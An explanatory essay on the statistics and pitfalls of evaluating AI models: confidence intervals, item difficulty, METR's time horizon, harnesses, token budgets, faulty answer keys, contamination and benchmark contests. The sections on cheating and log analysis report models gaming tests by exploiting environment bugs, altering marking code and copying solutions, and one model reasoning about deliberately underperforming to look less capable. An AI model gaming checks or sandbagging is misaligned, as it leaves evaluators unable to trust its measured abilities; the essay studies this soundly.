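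Items often come in groups, too. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller's correction, which he takes from the social sciences, adds a term for items in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items within a group. If scores within a group rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, this correction raised the standard error for DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The CSIS foreign policy benchmark needs the same correction because it repeats each scenario with many different countries.

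When two models answer the same items, comparing their results item by item gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing their overall scores. Suppose that one model solves 630 of 1,000 items and another solves 600. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 3 points with a margin of error of 4.3, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose that both models solved 540 of the same items and both failed 310. The comparison then depends on the other 150, of which the first model solved 90 and the second 60. Using the item-by-item differences reduces the margin to 2.4 points, and the first model does look better. This method requires no extra testing, but the tester needs the results for each item, which developers seldom publish.

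Miller also calculates that, under fairly typical assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent items to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 198 items, the smallest difference a test could reliably detect is 13.2 points if the model answers each item once, or 7.5 points if it answers each item ten times. Some testers try to reduce noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn noise that repeated answers would average out into noise that remains.

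The standard formula breaks down on small sets. If a model solves 20 items out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for scores near 0% or 100%, runs from 84% to 100%. For a model that fails all 20, it runs from 0% to 16%, and that upper limit matters if the items are steps towards a weapon. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes this criticism. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual margins when n is large. Many of the most expensive evaluations have well under a few hundred items.

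*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which concerns the items on the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which concerns the wider pool of items. In Miller's example, a test has 100 items whose difficulty varies evenly from hopeless to trivial. With one answer per item, the standard error is 4.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 for generalized accuracy. With ten answers per item, the error for benchmark accuracy falls to 1.3, but the error for generalized accuracy falls only to 3.2, because repeating the same questions provides no information about the questions left out. A tester who uses the benchmark accuracy error to support a claim about the wider pool therefore overstates the evidence.

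Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from the items. According to Future Ethics, a small lab that summarised the report, evaluators should also state their statistical model and its assumptions, and sometimes report more than one model. This seems a modest request, given how few benchmark papers use any statistics to compare results.

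### Why difficulty matters

More items don't help much if they are the wrong ones. *Item response models*, which testing companies use for school examinations, show why. In the simplest version, each model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The information that an item gives about ability is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. For this curve, the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so

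information = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)

An item that the model solves half the time gives 0.25 units of information about its ability. An item that it solves 98% of the time gives 0.0196, about one-thirteenth as much, so a tester would need nearly 1,300 of these easy items to match 100 of the first kind. The same is true of items so hard that the model solves them only 2% of the time.

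This is consistent with the formula for the standard error, which makes a score of 98% more precise than a score of 50%. Near the top of the scale, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. In this statistical model, going from 98% to 99% takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 67%. A test can therefore measure the percentage very accurately and still give only a rough estimate of the AI system's ability.

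*Saturation* occurs when leading models' scores cluster near the top of the scale, and a *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom. Researchers once tested new methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that they now consider it solved, with accuracy at about 99.87%.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in fourteen months. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved two or three of the 50 problems, or about 5%. An item that a model solves 5% of the time gives about a fifth of the maximum information, and two models that solve nothing get the same score however much their abilities differ. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath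 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The rise from 5% to 98% is strong evidence that models got better at such problems, but the test can't measure further improvement. Errors in the answer key can also create a ceiling well below 100%, since a perfect model loses a point wherever the key is wrong.

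A test can be uninformative even when the average score is near 50%. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the rest averages 50%, but none of the items is near the limit of its ability. A good test needs items whose difficulty covers the range of ability models might have, with many close to the level that matters for the decision.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces perhaps the best-known chart of AI progress, and the chart depends heavily on having tasks of the right difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure it uses, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model would complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can work by itself.

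METR first needs the human times. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). Where it has no reliable time, it relies on an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

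P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. This is the item response model again, with log t as the difficulty, log h as the ability and an adjustable slope, but METR takes difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' answers.

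The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. The model fails half the time on tasks at the 50% horizon, so the 12-hour figure is not the length of job people can reliably hand over.

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The same article gives estimates for Sol ranging from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from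 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR computes such intervals with a *bootstrap*. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. When a handful of tasks determine the upper end, a draw that misses one or two of them gives a very different horizon. The top of the Mythos interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, which is about eleven months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

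The choice of curve also matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports what happened when Opus 4.6's results were changed so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The curve has to flatten to fit failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later, so removing those failures shortened the horizon. Dropping the public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human times might cut it by about a third, though METR is very unsure of that figure. All these estimates fall within the interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours.

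*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers questions that GPT-6 Astra has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. The data included no long tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would score zero on all of them, lowered it to about 19 minutes. That assumption may well be right, but the eightfold drop shows that the original estimate depended mostly on the shape of the curve.

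METR has since built harder tests. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a competition to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of philosophical and other conceptual arguments to rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates the time-horizon work. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models still improved exponentially on some capabilities but did worse where the work needed judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Because every model failed, the task reveals a limit that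 the older suite couldn't, but it can't show which model came closest, a problem known as a floor effect.

Better confidence intervals won't show whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's older tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's data on its own research work, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He objects mainly to the extrapolations, and his argument doesn't undermine the measurements on METR's own tasks. Still, a company that uses METR's horizon for planning should expect a shorter one on its own messier projects.

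### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A model that succeeds 95% of the time can still be unreliable on longer jobs. If a job requires ten such successes in a row, and the attempts are independent, the model has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of completing it.

Testers use two measures that pull in opposite directions. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed:

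pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (pass@k, with k = 10) is 97%, while its chance of succeeding all 10 times (pass^k) is less than one in 100,000. Someone trying to break into a computer system may need only one success and can often tell when an attempt has worked, so pass@k is the better guide to that danger. A company that lets a model pay its invoices cares about pass^k because it needs every payment to be right. Average accuracy alone is a poor guide in either case.

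Both formulas apply to one task with a fixed success rate, so putting a benchmark's average in place of p is a mistake. A model that averages 95% might solve every task 95% of the time, or it might always solve 95% of the tasks and never solve the others. In the second case, ten attempts at a task picked at random all succeed 95% of the time, and further attempts at a failed task are useless. Real models are somewhere in between, and finding out where requires repeated attempts at each task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

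Establishing high reliability requires many trials and a test with very few errors. Even with no failures, a tester needs 299 independent successes to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 99%. A few broken tasks would make the measurement invalid, since a model can't score 99% on a test where 2% of the answer key is wrong. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

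### Do rankings survive?

There is some good evidence that benchmarks can show which model is better even when scores drop on new test data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old sets went with even larger gains on the new ones. If years of tuning to the old test sets had produced most of the apparent progress, the newest models should have lost their lead.

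The item response model gives a simple explanation: if the new pictures are slightly harder, b goes up for every model, so every score falls but the order stays the same. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested a bigger change with *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with very different contents. They retrained well-known model designs on it, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet.

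The computer scientist Moritz Hardt includes such results in a broader account of why benchmarks worked. In an extract published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed over them for years. By the usual theory, this should have made the scores worthless. In his talk *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), Hardt counted the external validity of model rankings among the findings that challenge conventional wisdom.

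Hardt sees problems with benchmarks. His *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the critics' case that competitive pressure encourages gaming and that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with Hardt, says he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

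The evidence from image models applies only partly to language models. Competitors on ImageNet mostly trained on the same pictures, so a better score usually meant a better method. Language model developers choose their own training data and rarely disclose it. A model trained heavily on material resembling the test can move up the ranking without being better at anything else.

A stable order also requires the tests to measure roughly the same thing. Wang and colleagues got different orders from three agent-safety benchmarks, and combining such rankings can fail to produce any consistent order. Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three benchmarks. Averaging the scores would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on how the tester scaled and weighted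 the benchmarks.

Rankings are also most stable when the models are far apart. The image models that Recht and colleagues tested spanned years of progress, while a buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other. On the corrected FrontierMath set, one problem is worth 2.3 points, so a single algebra error could make two models near the top swap places.

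## How test conditions change a score

Two models can swap places in a ranking when the tester changes the harness (the software around them), even if neither model changes. A score depends on the model, the harness, the budget and the scoring rule together. A poor choice of harness, budget or scoring rule, or a fault in the test items, can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### One model, two scores

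The day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on the same test. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score reflects how many actions they need compared with people.

The two runs differed in what the model could remember. With the *standard harness*, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the *provider adapter*, it also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the history grew long, the software replaced older parts with a summary (*compaction*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of "reasoning effort", the setting that controls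 how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, provider adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
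| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort, and the run cost less. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences, such as 98.4% against 99.9%, mean little.

The argument over harnesses had begun in July with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. With retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

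François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that companies could not use harnesses built for the benchmark but could use general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

The 62.7% score is useful for comparing models under one interface, while the 99.9% score is evidence of what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI quoted the higher figure at launch and declared the benchmark saturated. Many reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake and says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still about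 eight times as high.

A shared interface treats all models alike but can still put some at a disadvantage, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. The adapter score doesn't by itself show that Astra is ahead of its rivals, because they may gain just as much from a better harness. According to TNW, Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The standard score is therefore better for ranking models, and the adapter score is better for judging what someone could do with Astra. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence based on either score.

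### How much the harness usually matters

The gap is unusually large, but smaller ones are common. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 2 to 4 point gains that papers routinely present as meaningful advances.

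Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Claude beat GPT in one adjustable harness and lost to it in the other three, by as much as 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports reversals.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports the opposite. Three models tackled 36 research and development tasks in three harnesses, and their order never changed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks, and finds that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. That figure comes from a regression of roughly this form:

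score = benchmark difficulty + model effect + harness effect + error

The equation has no term for how well a particular model suits a particular harness. If a harness added 10 points to Claude's score and took 10 from GPT's, its average effect would be zero. The regression is decent evidence that choosing a model matters more, on average, than choosing a harness, but it can't rule out the reversals, which are most likely between models that already score close together.

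### Token budgets

A tight token limit usually makes a model look worse. In a study for the UK AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, they allowed 5 million tokens, about 78 times the typical limit of 64,000. Models could summarise their own history and submit up to 999 answers. The researchers also used data from two earlier hacking tests.

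Scores kept rising well past the usual budget limits on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking tests, but rose less on other tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A tester who keeps the old limit may therefore miss a larger share of ability with each new model.

These gains need careful interpretation. In one version of the experiment, the software showed whether each answer was right. Hackers get similar feedback because they can see whether an attempt worked, but a doctor asking a model for a diagnosis does not. McFadyen and colleagues so ran a second version in which the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Their FrontierMath sample also had just 12 problems, so each was worth about 8 percentage points.

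*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) extends the range to 100 million tokens and rates each system against itself at different budgets. It uses Elo, the chess rating on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts of the same quality as the other, the odds are ten to one that it has the best attempt, so spending ten times as many tokens on separate attempts adds 400 points. All four agent systems kept improving throughout the range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined, eventually falling below the 400 points that separate attempts would have added.

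Giving a model more tokens doesn't always raise its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model used up its token budget on a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget made almost no difference. A low score that stays flat as the budget grows is better evidence that a model can't do the tasks than a low score at one small budget, although time-outs or poor handling of memory can also keep a score flat.

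### Faulty answer keys

An answer key can be so strict that it fails correct work, or so lax that it passes work that is wrong or incomplete.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and then hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features it never mentioned. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, but nothing in the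 description suggests that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% fault rate applies to the 138 audited problems, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered failed problems, and bad tests are more common among these than in the whole set because a bad test can cause a failure. The audit found about 82 faulty problems. Based on the audit alone, the rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 16.4% (82/500), if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound, to 88.8% (444/500), if they are all faulty.

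Auditing only failures also misses tests that are too lax. When a test passes wrong code, the problem counts as solved, so the audit never checks it. Such an audit therefore tends to make the model look better than its score. Checking a random sample of the solved problems too would correct this. If the engineers had checked 100 of the other 362 problems and found 10 faulty, they could have estimated 82 + 36 = 118 faulty problems in all, or about 24%.

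OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then audited that as well and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, models' attempts and tests for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate review by software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI gives an overall figure of about 30%. This audit did look for lax tests, which were the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks. But nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share of broken tasks could well be higher.

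The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of faulty tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the top model must have earned at least 7.7 points on faulty ones. It may have passed lax tests with incorrect solutions, guessed what the description left out, or remembered the original solution. The faults therefore both raised and lowered scores, so simple subtraction can't correct the 80.3%.

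Epoch AI audited the whole FrontierMath set. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, as Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had thus mostly lowered models' scores, as one would expect in mathematics, where a model's wrong answer will rarely match a wrong answer in the key.

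### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, and it inflates the model's score. Public programming problems are especially prone to contamination because developers train models on the open-source projects that the problems come from.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. One problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the project that had added such a setting.

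To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit what they had memorized. Because GPT-5 could see the answer while asking, a second AI judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

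This kind of probing can prove exposure but can't rule it out, since a model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it. It also doesn't show how many points the exposure added. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't publish an estimate of their scores without that exposure.

Another way to detect contamination is to compare scores on public and secret items. ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" games, which it shows only to companies that agree not to keep the data, and compares the scores with those on public games. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so equal scores on both sets would not rule out contamination. ARC Prize concedes that some games may leak over time because it has to send them to the companies' servers, and it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

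Secret or freshly written items prevent a model from memorising those particular answers, but a developer can still train heavily on similar ones. Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath keeps all but 12 of its problems private, and its errors remained until Epoch's own review. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so whether those problems stay secret from OpenAI's models depends on the company's internal rules.

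Even if the answer key is secret, a model can copy the solution if the test environment contains it. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When the model cheats

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows how much one scoring rule can matter. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected this in Sol more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

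| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first estimate is too low if Sol could have done some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, since we can't tell from a cheating attempt whether an honest one would have succeeded. Any cheating that METR missed would raise the estimate. Counting cheating as success treats beating the test as equivalent to doing the work, and gives a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

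Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. If a model cheats mainly where it can't succeed honestly, leaving those attempts out also makes it look more capable than it is.

The rule also determines Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This evidence is weaker, and some of it comes from the developer. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence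 how often a model cheats.

A company that needs working software can't use a program that merely satisfies METR's scorer. Finding a way around a test is still a skill, and the cheating is the most important result for a claim about how a model behaves when it is strongly driven to get a high score.

### Reading the logs

A pass or fail mark can't show whether a model cheated or its tools broke. To find out, someone has to read the log, the step-by-step record of what the model saw and did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks and leaderboards, and compared the faults they found with those reported by METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers.

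Some scores were too high because agents looked up answers online, took shortcuts through files that gave the solution away, or altered the code that marked them. Other faults lowered scores. On some benchmarks, trouble with tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict marking on another benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. Testers also counted refusals as failures, and one model reasoned about answering wrongly on purpose to avoid looking too capable. Because the review is a catalogue of documented cases, it doesn't show whether scores are more often too high or too low.

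Kirgis and colleagues then closely studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent plays a customer service worker and another model plays the customer. They measured pass^5, the chance of completing a task five times out of five. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer marked as correct broke the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

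The average score nearly doubled, from 20.8% over all 50 tasks to 40.0% over the 25 good ones, mostly because the average on the 25 bad ones was only 1.6%. Removing half the tasks will roughly double any average if agents almost never pass that half, so the result depends on the removed tasks really being faulty. Most of them probably are, because Kirgis and colleagues checked each by hand and another team had already reported many of the same errors. But the search, like OpenAI's first audit, started from tasks that agents nearly always failed, so it was less likely to find tasks that were too easy to pass.

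GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the rules. That comparison used only 13 tasks, but an airline would want to know about the difference.

Agents' logs can run to millions of tokens, so language models do much of the reading, and they make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the models' labels against human labels on logs that were not used to write the marking instructions.

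### Scoring the precautions

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, which is meant to show users, before they rely on a benchmark, how well its makers have guarded against such faults. Drawing on the documentation of 26 benchmarks, the paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. It groups these under coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness and how long the benchmark stays useful.

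Each possible failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, which experts estimate. Precautions reduce one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed:

points = severity − (reduced severity × reduced likelihood)

One risk is that developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. This risk has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts access, which the experts judged to cut the likelihood by 70%, so it gets 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public set of language puzzles, doesn't restrict access and gets no points.

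All 26 benchmarks scored with BenchRisk carried significant risk in at least one of its five areas. The scores are rough, because the severities are expert guesses and the scoring assumes that every failure is certain without precautions, which no one really thinks. When five of the researchers separately scored the bias benchmark BBQ, they agreed only moderately (0.53). BenchRisk also gives credit for precautions, which don't guarantee a correct answer key. Expert mathematicians vetted FrontierMath, for example, but many of its problems still needed fixing or removal. The list of failures is probably more useful than the total scores, since a benchmark's makers can work through it before they publish.

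### What a reader needs to be told

A published score should come with at least the following:

1. The exact version of the model and its reasoning effort.
2. The harness, including its tools and memory, and whether anyone built it for this benchmark.
3. The limit on tokens, time or money, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached it.
4. The number of attempts, which of them counted, and whether the model found out when an answer was right.
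5. The version of the items, whether the model could have seen them, and whether anyone has checked the passed items as well as the failed ones.
6. How the scorer treated cheating, refusals and crashes, with the result under another rule if that would change the conclusion.

A single sentence can report a score along with many of its test conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort, with the standard harness, in one run that cost $26,098. Where safety or policy depends on the result, McFadyen and colleagues would replace the single score with a curve that shows performance at each budget, and compare models over the same range of budgets.

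Readers also need to know when a figure has changed. TNW reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five scores in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, harness and grading are all still changing. Chen suggested that companies should have to say what changed.

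## Contests for essays, benchmarks and test designs

Most of the tests described so far began with a small team deciding what was worth testing. In a contest, organisers describe what they want and offer a prize to outsiders who can supply it.

AI evaluation contests differ in what people enter. In the oldest kind, entrants submit an AI system and the organisers run it on a fixed test. In others, entrants submit an essay, a finished benchmark, or a design for a test that nobody has built yet. In autumn 2026, a group at Stanford University ran a contest for programs that predict which questions an AI system will get right. A computer can mark a system's answers or a set of predictions, but judging an essay depends on the reader's opinion. Nobody may know whether a test design is good until somebody builds it.

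### An early warning

The American businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for the first computer program that judges couldn't tell from a person in conversation, and a smaller annual prize for the most humanlike entry. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston in 1991, ten judges typed messages to hidden partners, some programs and some people. No program could then keep up an open conversation, so the organisers limited each partner to one topic and told the judges not to use trickery.

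Joseph Weintraub won the contest with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", and half the judges took it for a person. His choice of topic exploited a weakness in the rules. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber explained that an irrelevant reply passes for a joke in a whimsical conversation, so the program could do well without understanding anything.

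Shieber compared the Loebner Prize to an annual award for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day. Since nobody knew how to fly, it would have gone to whoever put the best springs on their shoes. He thought experts should award the prize for real advances and withhold it in years without one. Entrants work towards the judging rule, whatever the sponsor intended, and a prize for the best entry is awarded even if every entry is poor.

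### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models learn by predicting the next word in text written by people. Larger models with more training predict better and usually get better at other tasks too. But people write down mistakes, clichés and prejudices, and a model that predicts those well might do worse at some tasks than a weaker model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran in 2022 to find such tasks. *Inverse scaling* means that performance on a task gets worse as a model gets better at what its developers trained it to do.

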